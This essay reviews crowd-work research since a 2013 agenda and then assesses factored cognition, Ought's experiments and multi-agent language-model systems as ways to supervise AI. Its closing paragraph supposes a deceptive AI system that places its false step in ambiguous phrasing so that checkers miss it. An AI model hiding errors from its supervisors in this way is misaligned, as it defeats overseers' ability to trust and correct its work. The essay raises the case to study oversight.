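
Irani and Silberman, who had built the requester-review site Turkopticon, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the ethics of human computation. They had earlier asked workers on Mechanical Turk what should go into a "Workers' Bill of Rights". Of 67 respondents, 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 wanted faster payment and 14 mentioned fair pay. Only seven asked for a minimum wage or minimum payment. The question was deliberately provocative, so it probably drew out complaints, and later data from workers' browsers showed a rejection rate of only 0.6%. But Amazon's terms gave requesters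 the rights to rejected work, which let them use it without paying.

Other critics saw a problem for labour law. *Readings* (2013), a reading list on the ethics of crowd work, includes articles by the legal scholars Miriam Cherry and Alek Felstiner on minimum wages and employment law online. Irani and Silberman describe a 1985 precedent, *Donovan v. DialAmerica*, about people paid per task to look up telephone numbers at home. The company called them independent contractors, but the courts ruled they were employees entitled to the minimum wage. In 2012, a worker sued the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower under the same law.

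These critics had a different idea of the remedy from Kittur and colleagues, who mainly asked what researchers could build. *From critical design to critical infrastructure*, an essay about Turkopticon, calls crowdsourcing "one case where design can't solve the problem" because the economic forces behind it are too large. Irani and Silberman thought Amazon had little reason to put workers first while it earned money from task volume and had more workers than it needed. If that was right, researchers could show that a fairer platform worked and still fail to persuade anyone to adopt it.

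Workers did not agree on a remedy either. In the Bill of Rights survey, some wanted a union and others opposed one. Irani and Silberman also found that for each worker who needed the money for rent or groceries, another did the tasks for fun or to "kill time". A career ladder would matter little to the second group.

Kittur and colleagues accepted part of the criticism, writing that labour regulation was outside the usual expertise of scientists and designers but necessary for crowd work to have a good future. They also called for better ways to report abusive requesters. But none of their three design goals included a minimum rate of pay or a way for workers to appeal when a requester kept the work and refused to pay.

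## What became of the 2013 agenda

Of the twelve research areas in the 2013 agenda, workers were least interested in helping to train AI, which became by far the largest business. Researchers and companies achieved several of the other aims in ways that Kittur and colleagues had not described, and dropped some.

| Aim | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows for open-ended work | Met in another form | Fixed plans held back human teams on complex jobs, but developers now use similar plans to link calls to language models |
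| Teams assembled at short notice | Met for experts | Hired designers and programmers turned a sketch into a tested prototype in a day |
| Hierarchy | Met in another form | Small companies and agencies took on crowd work as a unit |
| Quality control for open-ended work | Met in another form | AI companies pay experts to write detailed criteria and review one another's work |
| Software that guides workers | Met without the safeguards | Software interviews and monitors workers, who have little say over it |
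| Reputation that workers can carry with them | Dropped | Ratings stayed on the platform that issued them |
| Career ladders | Dropped | Companies hired people who already had the skills |
| New platforms built by researchers | Met in another form | Daemo stayed small, while Prolific grew as a market for surveys |
| Crowds training AI | Met | Annotation became an industry worth billions of dollars |

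### Teams that could not change the plan

The agenda's idea of developing a napkin sketch in one afternoon nearly came true a year later, when its co-author Michael Bernstein and others introduced *flash teams*, groups of paid experts that software assembles for one project. A flash team's plan lists the expertise each task needs, what the worker will receive and what they must hand over. The software uses the plan to hire freelancers on Upwork (formerly oDesk) and to pass work between them. It can also let one person start working from another's unfinished output.

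In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014) tested the method with 22 experts in six teams. The flash teams finished a design task in about 13 hours of work, while teams that managed themselves needed about 24. Bernstein writes in *Research Statement* that the consulting firm Accenture used the method to make high-quality products at a sixth of the typical cost, but doesn't explain how this was measured.

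Flash teams did well when somebody already knew the right steps. According to slides by Bernstein (2017), they could improve an interface or animate a given idea, but not design a product or make a film. The researchers looked for a way to plan these larger jobs but failed to find a process "structured enough for computation to help, without over-constraining it".

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) studied 22 workers in six teams that followed workflows to build web software, using activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also kept workers from changing the plan as they learned more. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a page of student notes that seems to summarise this study, gives two reasons: workers who saw a better option could not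 adopt it within the workflow's constraints, and separate steps encouraged them to focus on their own step instead of the product. A companion page notes that teams organised by role, without a workflow, adapted more easily but sometimes missed essential steps.

If user tests showed that nobody wanted a design's main feature, a manager would call the designer back. In a fixed workflow, the designer would already have handed over the files and left, and the programmer's next task would still be to build the feature. The agenda called for workers to be able to stop the process in cases like this.

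Six case studies can't justify the word "ever" in the title, so Retelny and colleagues rely on research about organisations, which holds that people pursuing a sufficiently complex goal always have to revise their plans. If so, no plan fixed in advance will be enough. But a workflow can include loops and branches. In some crowd algorithms, workers who see part of a problem propose partial solutions, and the software keeps requesting more until the result passes a test. This can work for a conference timetable, because software can check it for clashes, but there is no such test for whether a product is good.

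The study's evidence has other limits. All six teams were building web software, and the researchers belonged to the group that had developed flash teams. The 2014 experiment also had 22 experts in six teams, so the two studies may describe some of the same people. Case studies can't show how often the changes that workers wanted would have improved the product. In response to the problem, the researchers organised experts into teams with roles and a hierarchy that members could change as they worked. In *Leading the Future of Work*, Valentine and Bernstein still recommend such teams, now with AI to help recruit and manage them.

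Other companies tried workflows on their own staff. At the Japanese telecoms company NTT, two full-time engineers divided the programming of a web application into microtasks for six employees, who did them between other projects. This kept confidential code inside the company, but the tasks were no longer offered through an open call.

In the largest new use of workflows, language models do the steps instead of people. Developers link several calls to a model into a *chain*, in which each call does one step and passes on its output. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyses 107 papers and finds that designers of chains can use many of the same methods as designers of crowd workflows. For example, both can ask for several independent answers when they want variety. Work on chains continues the research on workflows, but not the hope that workflows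 would provide better jobs.

### Companies instead of fluid crowds

Hierarchy came mainly from organised groups that applied for jobs as a single entity, rather than from crowds whose members took turns as managers. Kittur and colleagues had also mentioned the possibility of groups applying together. In *An Examination of the Work Practices of Crowdfarms*, Wang, Papangelis and colleagues (2021) interviewed people from 53 Chinese "crowdfarms", small companies for which crowd work is a key part of the business. Two of China's largest platforms, with around 19 million active workers between them, offer simple clicking tasks as well as engineering and software jobs, which often need more skills than one worker has. Upwork introduced a service for agencies in 2019.

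A crowdfarm has an ordinary hierarchy, in which the boss of one job is normally also the boss of the next. It differs from other small firms mainly in finding its customers through a platform.

There is some evidence that stable groups also do better work. In one field experiment, 96 Mechanical Turk workers wrote Google advertisements for Kickstarter projects in teams of three or four. Some teams stayed together for five rounds, while the researchers reshuffled the others after each round. In the last round, the stable teams' advertisements received twice as many clicks as those of the reshuffled teams. A market that treats workers as interchangeable loses this advantage, even if it divides tasks well.

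### Daemo, Dynamo and Prolific

Daemo was the most ambitious of the new markets the agenda had called for. Bernstein's group at Stanford designed it with volunteers from around the world, and workers and requesters were meant to govern it together. A new task first went to a few workers, and the requester could use their feedback to correct unclear instructions before posting the rest of the work.

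Daemo also gave requesters a reason to rate workers honestly. Workers whom a requester rated highly got early access to that requester's next tasks, so a requester who gave everyone five stars would get poor workers back. In a related two-week trial, workers formed "guilds" and assessed one another's work without knowing whose it was. Their ratings matched measured quality better than the usual signals on crowd platforms did.

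Daemo never became a serious rival to Mechanical Turk. A search engine is useful to its first user, but a market needs many workers to attract requesters and vice versa, and good ratings and fair rules don't solve that problem. The agenda's comparison of new platforms with Google obscured this difficulty.

Prolific solved this problem by starting with a narrower market. Two doctoral students in Britain founded the company in 2014 to recruit participants for research studies. It requires requesters to pay a minimum hourly rate, and it shows that young researchers could build a successful platform with better rules on pay. But its typical task was a survey, which each person completes alone, so it did little for complex crowd work. Workers don't own Prolific, and no worker-owned market for microtasks reached a comparable size.

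Bernstein's group also built Dynamo, which helped Mechanical Turk workers organise and kept their campaigns moving by setting deadlines for debates. Workers used it to run a press campaign and write ethical guidelines for academic requesters, which hundreds of workers and researchers signed. Bernstein reports that the workers also won policy changes from Amazon. Dynamo was closer to what the agenda's critics had wanted than to the agenda itself, because it gave workers a way to put pressure on the existing platform.

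### Reputation, pay and careers

The agenda called for "lasting and transferable" records of workers' reputations. Daemo's ratings were better than an approval rate, but they applied only on Daemo. A platform has little reason to let workers take their ratings elsewhere, because experienced workers are less likely to switch if they have to start again as beginners. Someone with 10,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk was a newcomer on every other platform, and the record lost its remaining value when the service closed.

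On pay, researchers produced a useful tool that nobody had to use. Bernstein's group varied how much time workers had to answer a question and measured how often they got it wrong. The time in which 90% answer correctly is an estimate of how long the task really takes. If this is 12 seconds, a requester who wants to pay $15 an hour should offer:

$15 × 12 / 3,600 = 5 cents

This made it easier for a well-meaning requester to pay fairly, but it gave the others no reason to pay more.

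Career ladders made the least progress. MobileWorks, the agenda's main example of a company that promoted workers, later became LeadGenius and switched to finding potential customers for sales teams. Bernstein's group tried connecting workers with experienced mentors. But when AI companies began paying well for expert judgment, they mostly recruited lawyers, doctors and programmers who had trained elsewhere. Experienced picture taggers had no obvious way into those jobs, and software was taking over the simple tasks that beginners might have started with.

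### Cheaper labels

Even researchers who wanted better jobs for crowds spent much of their effort making labels cheaper. Bernstein's group helped develop a method that made labelling five times faster by using the hierarchy among labels. If a picture contains no animal, for example, nobody needs to ask whether it contains a dog, a cat or a horse. The builders of ImageNet used the method for their 2014 competition.

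Another method showed workers each picture for as little as a tenth of a second. Workers pressed a key when they saw the right kind of object, but they often reacted after the next picture had appeared. The software showed the pictures to several people in different orders and used typical reaction times to work out which picture each person had meant. This was about ten times faster than ordinary labelling, with the same precision.

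Such methods divided the work even more finely, the opposite of what the agenda wanted for workers. Kittur and colleagues warned that combining crowds and AI might lead to "mechanized workers or human-imitating machines". Both happened, since workers' labels and ratings trained the language models that now do many crowd tasks.

### Twelve years of conference papers

Research moved in a different direction from the industry. In *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025) reviewed all 250 papers that the field's main conference published from 2013 to 2024. They converted each title into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places titles with similar meanings close together. They then averaged each year's embeddings and measured how far the average moved from one year to the next.

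The early papers were mainly about labelling, quality control, incentives and applications. From about 2018, the conference moved gradually towards fairness, explanations of AI decisions, and how people and AI systems make decisions together. Oppenlaender and colleagues also counted pairs of words that often occurred in the same sentence. The pair "task" and "worker" disappeared from titles and abstracts in 2021, and "crowd" and "worker" in 2023, replaced by pairs such as "human" and "AI".

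The researchers reasoned that a revolution in the field would show up as a sudden jump in the average position. They found no such jump, and concluded that the field might be in a crisis but had not replaced its basic assumptions.

The lack of a jump is weak evidence, because the conference is so small. It published only about 21 papers a year, so the average moves noticeably even if the field doesn't change. If each year's titles were a random sample from the same field, the distance between two yearly averages would typically be:

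√(2/21) ≈ 0.31

times the typical distance of a single title from the average. For CSCW, a related conference with about 257 papers a year, the figure is only 0.09. Oppenlaender and colleagues suggest that CSCW's small movements may reflect stable topics, but its size alone could explain much of the difference. At HCOMP, a moderate jump could be lost in the noise. The gradual drift is more convincing, because it continued over several years and also appears in the word pairs.

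A pair of words can also disappear while researchers still study its subject, especially when there are only about 20 abstracts. The theme of the 2024 conference was "Responsible Crowd Work for Better AI". Titles contain little information about methods, so a researcher who replaced crowd workers with a language model but kept the same question would hardly affect the results. Much of the research on complex crowd work also appeared elsewhere. The agenda and the study of fixed workflows were both CSCW papers, so we can't tell from HCOMP papers when that line of research faded.

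HCOMP did not meet in 2025 because it was leaving AAAI, according to the ACM Collective Intelligence Conference's *Sponsors* page (2025). A merger of the two conferences was under discussion. Instead, HCOMP returned in 2026 under the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), keeping its initials but changing its name to the ACM Conference on Human-AI Complementarity and Alignment. It met near Washington together with the Collective Intelligence conference from September 27 to 30, and Mechanical Turk closed on the last day. The next meeting will be in Tokyo in September 2027.

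ACM HCOMP's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists three groups of topics, covering how people and AI systems work together, how people can keep AI systems aligned with human aims, and how people contribute to AI systems. "Crowdsourcing and human computation", once the name of the whole conference, is now one of five topics in the third group.

### Why labelling won

The 2013 agenda predicted that crowds would take on parts of almost any job, but most of the money went to labelling. In a 2010 interview that Silberman quotes, a well-known Mechanical Turk worker said she expected crowdsourcing to play a fairly insignificant part in future employment. She said, "I don't think most work can be done this way", and added that most of the remaining work paid too little for people to bother.

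The most familiar explanation now, that AI became able to do the tasks, fits only the years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when workers began using language models themselves and requesters began replacing workers with them. It can't explain why the conference had started to drift by about 2018, or why Bernstein's group had already given up on fixed workflows for complex goals in 2017, because no software could then design a product or write a good news article. Image recognition had improved greatly by that time, but this increased the demand for labels.

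If researchers were following new topics, their papers should have changed gradually while the industry carried on. HCOMP's record fits this well, since its titles became more similar to those of a separate conference on fairness and accountability in AI after that conference first met in 2018. But HCOMP moved away from labelling in the same years that companies were buying more of it, so this explanation accounts for the research but not the market. It also doesn't explain why complex crowd work failed to hold researchers' interest.

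Another explanation is that platforms kept pay and trust too low for anything better to develop. Silberman describes a cycle that could cause this. Workers who may lose their pay for no stated reason spend less time on each task, so the results get worse. Requesters respond with stricter checks, which cost money and make workers trust them even less. In Silberman's view, the agenda's pessimistic scenario was already real on Mechanical Turk. These problems were present from the start, so their timing neither supports nor undermines the explanation. If it is right, though, complex workflows should succeed on a better platform. The experts in flash teams came from a market with higher pay and fuller work histories, and they still could not work around a bad plan. Low trust probably made all crowd work worse, but removing it would not have been enough to make complex workflows succeed.

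Cost offers a stronger explanation. Somebody has to design and test a workflow before it produces anything. If this costs *F*, each run costs *c*, and one capable person would do the job for *h*, the workflow saves money only after more than

*F* / (*h* − *c*)

runs. CrowdForge's news story about popular music cost about $100 in payments to workers. Suppose its designers spent 40 hours on the workflow, at $50 an hour, and a freelance journalist would have charged $200 for the story. The workflow would then start to save money only after 20 stories, provided that it suited every one of them and the results were as good. A requester with one story to write would hire the journalist. ImageNet's builders could spread the cost of their workflow over more than 160 million candidate pictures.

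As this explanation predicts, complex workflows struggled from the first prototypes onwards, whatever happened in AI, and requesters with unusual jobs went to freelancers.

A final possible explanation is that machine learning developers were the customers with money. If so, spending on labels should have risen with spending on AI, and companies should have reorganised around these customers. The dates fit this explanation too, and the change in the industry was well under way before ChatGPT. Neural networks took off after 2012, Scale AI opened in 2016, and the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018 and presented itself as an AI company.

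The last two explanations are compatible, and dates alone can't separate them, because buyers with money wanted the same repetitive work that made workflows cheap. Better evidence comes from AI companies, which had plenty of money when they began to buy complex work and wanted long, difficult answers in law, medicine and programming. They could have paid for workflows that split each answer among many workers, but in the Mercor project, one expert typically spent several hours on a whole task and other people reviewed it. Complex crowd workflows had therefore lacked something besides money.

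## What the record says about factored cognition

The AI companies that bought complex work gave each task to one expert, who saw all of it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, hope that a large group can instead answer a hard question even if each member does a small piece and knows little about the rest. This approach is called factored cognition.

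The nonprofit Ought, which Andreas Stuhlmüller founded, has tested this hypothesis with people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. If every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers do over 2,500 hours of thinking in total, with none of them thinking for more than 15 minutes.

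### From copies to training

Paul Christiano described a similar arrangement in 2016. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers as that person would if they had the same machine to help them. In effect, each copy can consult further copies without limit. Nobody could run such a tree, because each level multiplies its size. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) therefore proposed *iterated amplification*, which trains an AI system to approximate it. In outline:

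1. A person splits a hard question and gives the pieces to several copies of the current AI system.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. Developers train a new system to give such answers directly.
4. The new system replaces the old one, and the process repeats with harder questions.

If the training worked perfectly, each round would add a level to the tree, but answering a question would still take only one call to the system.

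The aim is to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for one person to judge. Developers usually train chatbots on people's opinions of short answers, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this fails when nobody can evaluate the result directly. In a talk on open-ended questions, Stuhlmüller gives the example "What are the risks of deploying this AI system?" If an AI system replied with a 1,000-page report, a worker who couldn't check it could only reward whichever version sounded better.

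With factored cognition, supervisors could split the report's argument into steps and have a different person check each one. A bad conclusion would be accepted only if somebody approved a bad step or the steps together didn't support it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this *factored evaluation*, as opposed to *factored generation*, in which people split the work itself.

### Four premises

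Factored cognition depends on four premises:

- The task divides into pieces.
- Someone who sees only one piece can do it.
- The answers recombine without losing what matters.
- Workers catch errors before they build up.

Crowds divided work easily when it came as a list, such as 10,000 photographs. On open-ended jobs, Turkomatic's workers could plan the division themselves only some of the time. The difficulty was finding the small steps. In principle, people who pass each other short questions and answers can carry out any computer program, but somebody has to find the program, and each person has only a few minutes to look for it. Whoever makes the first split commits everyone else to an approach, as Newton would have done if he had divided the longitude problem.

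Working on an isolated piece did little harm in annotation and even helped CrowdDB's workers give the right telephone numbers. But Chorus had to maintain a list of facts for workers who joined a conversation late. Context is hardest to supply when nobody knows it is missing. A doctor who reads a whole medical file may connect a drug on page 3 with a rash on page 40. If different people read the two pages, someone must already suspect the connection to ask about it.

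Recombining was simple for counts, votes and film ratings but harder for text. Scribe lost many correctly typed words when it merged its workers' captions. CrowdForge's workers turned a scientific paper into a readable news story but left out the most important finding.

### A hundred steps in a row

The fourth premise matters more as the work gets longer. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and each worker is right 99% of the time. The chance that every step is right is:

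0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If three workers do each step independently and the majority decides, each step is right with probability 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 99.97%. The chance for the whole job becomes:

0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

Paying for three times as many answers therefore turns a probable failure into a probable success, but only if workers make their mistakes independently. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a simple model of shared failure. With probability *ρ*, every worker on a step gives the same answer, which is as likely to be wrong as any single worker's. Otherwise their answers are independent. If one worker fails with probability *ε*, even an unlimited number of votes leaves each step with a failure rate of *ρε*. Applied to the 100-step job, this gives:

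| Correlation between workers' errors (*ρ*) | One answer per step | Three votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 80% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |

Anchan and Sen also prove that the correlation alone is not enough to predict the result. A correlation of 0.1 could come instead from about 0.4% of steps that are so confusing that slightly more than half of all workers get them wrong. Three votes per step would then give the job an 80% chance of success, but adding votes would eventually lower it to 66%, because the majority would choose the wrong answer at every confusing step.

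This is awkward for a plan based on copies. If you misunderstand a question, a copy of you who reads the same words will too. The copies could still catch each other's slips of attention, but not a mistaken belief they all share.

Voting also requires answers that can match. If each step produces a paragraph, somebody has to judge whether it is good. Suppose a checker catches a fraction *q* of the bad steps, never rejects a good one, and sends each bad step back for one independent retry. If workers fail with probability *e*, the failure rate per step becomes:

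*e*(1 − *q*) + *e* × *q* × *e*

With *e* = 1%, a checker who catches 90% of errors raises the job's chance of success from 37% to 90%, while one who catches half raises it only to 60%. If the 90% checker shares the worker's misunderstanding in half of all cases, they catch 45% of errors and the chance falls to 57%. Soylent's voters were about as good as the checker who catches half, but they also rejected some good suggestions, which the formula doesn't account for.

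### Ought's experiments

By July 2018, Ought (2018) had built two prototypes for splitting up questions, but had tested them only informally with single users. Such a test can't measure how much worse the answers get when each piece goes to someone who hasn't seen the others, because a person who does every piece remembers the others.

In the next experiment, described by Goldhaber and Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. The experiment ran from September to November 2018. Each person worked for up to ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

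The relay players spent 48 hours in total on the 40 problems. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so one person might have solved all 40 in the same time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay, because 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer and might have been solved with more turns. Players also had little time to develop a strategy. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone.

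The longest chain, with 41 players, probably failed because of one wrong line of code that nobody managed to find in ten minutes. One player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read what others had tried. The same player made the most progress on small, well-defined jobs, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players could therefore handle the isolated pieces once somebody had prepared them, but preparing them required understanding the problem.

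In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation because even moderately interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of subtasks. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku puzzle. If an expert or AI system can already write good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small pieces.

In the new experiments, two experts read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between the answers after asking up to six questions. Each question produced another pair of answers for a different judge to choose between, and so on. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the review.

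These trees also became too large. One grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months it still had no final answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only the rules of this game. Ought decided to design strategies itself and have several people do each piece so they could outvote mistakes. It had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

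Ought (2020) then tried a smaller task with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim that was clearly true or false, and supported it with subclaims and quotes. Another expert added quotes against the claim. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if the combined judgments supported every step.

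| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotes for and against it | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 69% |

About half of the claims were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each row. Under three other rules, the step-by-step method's accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The results also don't show whether adding subclaims was better than giving quotes alone. Ought called the method brittle, even after collecting 2,722 judgments on only 49 arguments.

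Some mistakes came from missing context. One false claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotes calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it fairly clear that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but the evidence was scattered and no short quote could correct the impression. More judges would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same misleading quotes.

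Ought expected larger trees to improve accuracy and hoped to reach five levels, but requiring every step to pass makes this harder. If each claim has three subclaims, a five-level tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. Assuming judges make mistakes independently, they would have to approve 99.8% of sound steps for 80% of true claims to pass. A more forgiving rule would pass more true claims, but also more false ones.

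By 2022, Ought was developing tools for programs in which language models do the subtasks. A tutorial, also called *Factored Cognition*, uses "recipes" to mean programs that describe how to split a task. It presents them as a way to supervise the steps of an AI system's reasoning instead of only the final result. A person could now spend days designing a recipe that models carried out in seconds, so whoever planned the work was no longer limited to 15 minutes.

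### Would better workers have succeeded?

Crowd workers' results are a poor basis for judging factored cognition. Most workers were anonymous and untrained, and many earned a few cents a task, so earning a living wage meant hurrying. Ought's thought experiment assumes assistants who are as capable and motivated as the person asking.

The crowd plans were also shallow and fixed, so CrowdForge's writers couldn't ask for a better outline. In Christiano's arrangement, a person can ask how to approach a problem, and then whether that approach is sensible, before dividing the work. This might prevent an early commitment to the wrong approach.

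Deep trees were too expensive for anyone to test with people. At $15 an hour, the two-level tree of 10,101 workers would cost about $38,000 for one question, and a third level would raise this to about $3.8 million. Advocates expected that difficult problems would need such trees, and planned to train models to imitate them rather than run them in full. A relay of ten or even 41 people is therefore a weak test of their idea.

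But better pay and training would not have fixed everything. The relay players were programmers, including people from OpenAI and Ought, but still lost track of one another's reasoning. The experts on Retelny and colleagues' flash teams often knew how to improve the plan but couldn't change it. Professional editors who couldn't see each other's changes could have made the same conflicting cuts as Soylent's workers.

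The crowd's failures therefore don't all apply equally to factored cognition. Pay and motivation can explain random clicking, careless summaries and some of the errors that voting missed, but they don't explain missing context and bad recombination well, because those depend on what the workers can see. Deeper trees also have more places where one person must summarise their work for another. Further questions can recover some of what a summary leaves out, but only if someone realises it is missing.

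### Language models as the workers

Language models remove several of these excuses, since they don't get bored, need no wages and can follow a long manual. In an early attempt in 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to break up questions such as which role a particular actress plays in *Finding Nemo*. Software searched Google for answers to the subquestions and combined them. The system answered about 30% of the original questions correctly.

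Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, studied attempts to rebuild whole crowd workflows with language models. As Ferrazzo notes, the attempts were a course assignment, and the results varied greatly with the complexity of the task. The models of 2023 are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence of what a workflow could do now.

The most impressive success is in Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a single language model usually failed beyond five or six disks.

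Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The software kept asking for answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, wrong answers always agree and errors are otherwise independent, the chance of completing *s* steps without a mistake is:

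1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)ˢ

If each answer is 99% accurate and a job has a million steps, requiring a three-vote lead at each step gives the job a 36% chance of success. A four-vote lead raises that to 99% and takes about four answers per step on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a job adds little to the number of answers needed per step.

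The model was more than 99% accurate, and a three-vote lead was enough for it to complete every move correctly. Its errors were not fully independent, since the first two answers to the same step were both wrong more often than chance would predict. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

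This is strong evidence that voting can stop errors from building up over a very long job. It is much weaker evidence for the other premises, because the Towers of Hanoi satisfies them unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. The position of the disks contains everything the next worker needs to know, so no context is lost. Joining the answers only requires listing the moves in order. Few important jobs are like this. For example, the state of a half-finished legal case or scientific theory doesn't fit in a short message.

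Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this by separating *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, which includes finding the strategy. They also had models propose ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers and vote on the proposals, with promising early results. But a way to split up multiplication was already known, and they leave open whether some important problems have no workable split, or none that anyone could find in a reasonable time.

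### When one model does better

A single worker loses no information in handoffs, so splitting a task is worthwhile only if it has some other advantage. In Anchan and Sen's model, the advantage is a shorter *context*, the text a language model has to take into account. Language models tend to make more mistakes as their context gets longer. Passing the work to a new copy with a short summary shortens the context, but the summary may omit something important.

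They illustrate the trade-off with an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, that checks a ledger of transactions. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. One that keeps everything in its context fails on 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th, while each handoff costs about 2%. For a ledger of 100 transactions, these assumptions give:

| How the work is divided | Chance of no mistakes |
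|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 0.002% |
| 20 agents do five transactions each | 16% |
| 100 agents do one transaction each | 5% |

Splitting the work helps a lot here, but one transaction per agent is too few. If *h* is the loss from one handoff and *a* is the extra loss from carrying one more transaction in the context, the best number of transactions per agent in a long job is about √(2*h*/*a*), which here is √(2 × 0.02/0.002), or about 4.5. For ledgers of up to 21 transactions, one agent handling the whole ledger does better than a new agent for every transaction. If a model's accuracy didn't fall as its context grew, splitting the work this way would never help.

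Anchan and Sen then measured both losses for a real model on a similar task. They predicted that dividing the work among agents that each did five steps would be better than using a single agent once the task reached ten steps. The divided system did better in all three tests, at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test tasks shorter than ten steps, where the formula predicts that a single agent would do better. They also used only one bookkeeping task, so the results don't establish how well the formula works elsewhere.

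The quality of the plan may matter more than the number of agents. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which an expert's way of splitting one task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Six systems that automatically organised groups of agents usually did worse than simply asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. Turkomatic's crowds also had difficulty planning.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, looked for tasks that suit splitting. They represent a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever one step depends on an earlier one. A *bridge edge* is a link whose removal would separate the network into two parts. It is a good place to split a task because it is the only link between those parts. If many links connected them, a new worker would need much of the old worker's context.

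The SAIGE paper compares its method, which tries to start new agents only at bridge edges, with a single agent and with three existing methods for coordinating several agents. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, out of 100.

| Task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Write a whole code repository | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
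| Research and write a report | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

On the two programming tasks, every method that split the work scored below the single agent. Splitting mostly helped with research and everyday tasks, whose parts depend less on one another. The results were much the same with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although SAIGE slightly beat the single agent at writing repositories. Some of the differences are only a point or two, and SAIGE's results come from its own designers, but the existing methods consistently scored below the single agent on programming.

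These tests allowed at most four agents, and an agent that received a subtask couldn't divide it further. When Yuan and colleagues relaxed these limits, adding agents or levels didn't reliably improve the results. This counts against the hope that deeper trees will keep getting more capable, though four agents and a few levels is a much smaller scale than Ought's 10,101 workers.

### Splitting the check instead of the work

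If a single agent writes better software than a group, developers have a reason to use it even when the group's work would be easier to supervise. Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting a task into tiny steps has safety benefits, because each model receives little information, has limited influence and can be small enough to pose less danger. Those benefits disappear if the developer gives the whole task to a more capable model.

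Supervisors could still split the evaluation. The single agent would write the program, and people or other models would check pieces of it against the requirements. This avoids making the agent work with missing context, but the checkers still have to find errors that involve several pieces. A change in one file may be dangerous only because of an assumption in another.

Most experiments with language models measure how often a system completes a task correctly, but a supervisor may also face a system that tries to hide its mistakes. Suppose checkers catch 99% of bad steps overall, but only half of those that depend on an ambiguous phrase. They will usually catch honest mistakes, because few of these will depend on such a phrase. A deceptive system could put its one false step in an ambiguous phrase every time and go undetected half the time.

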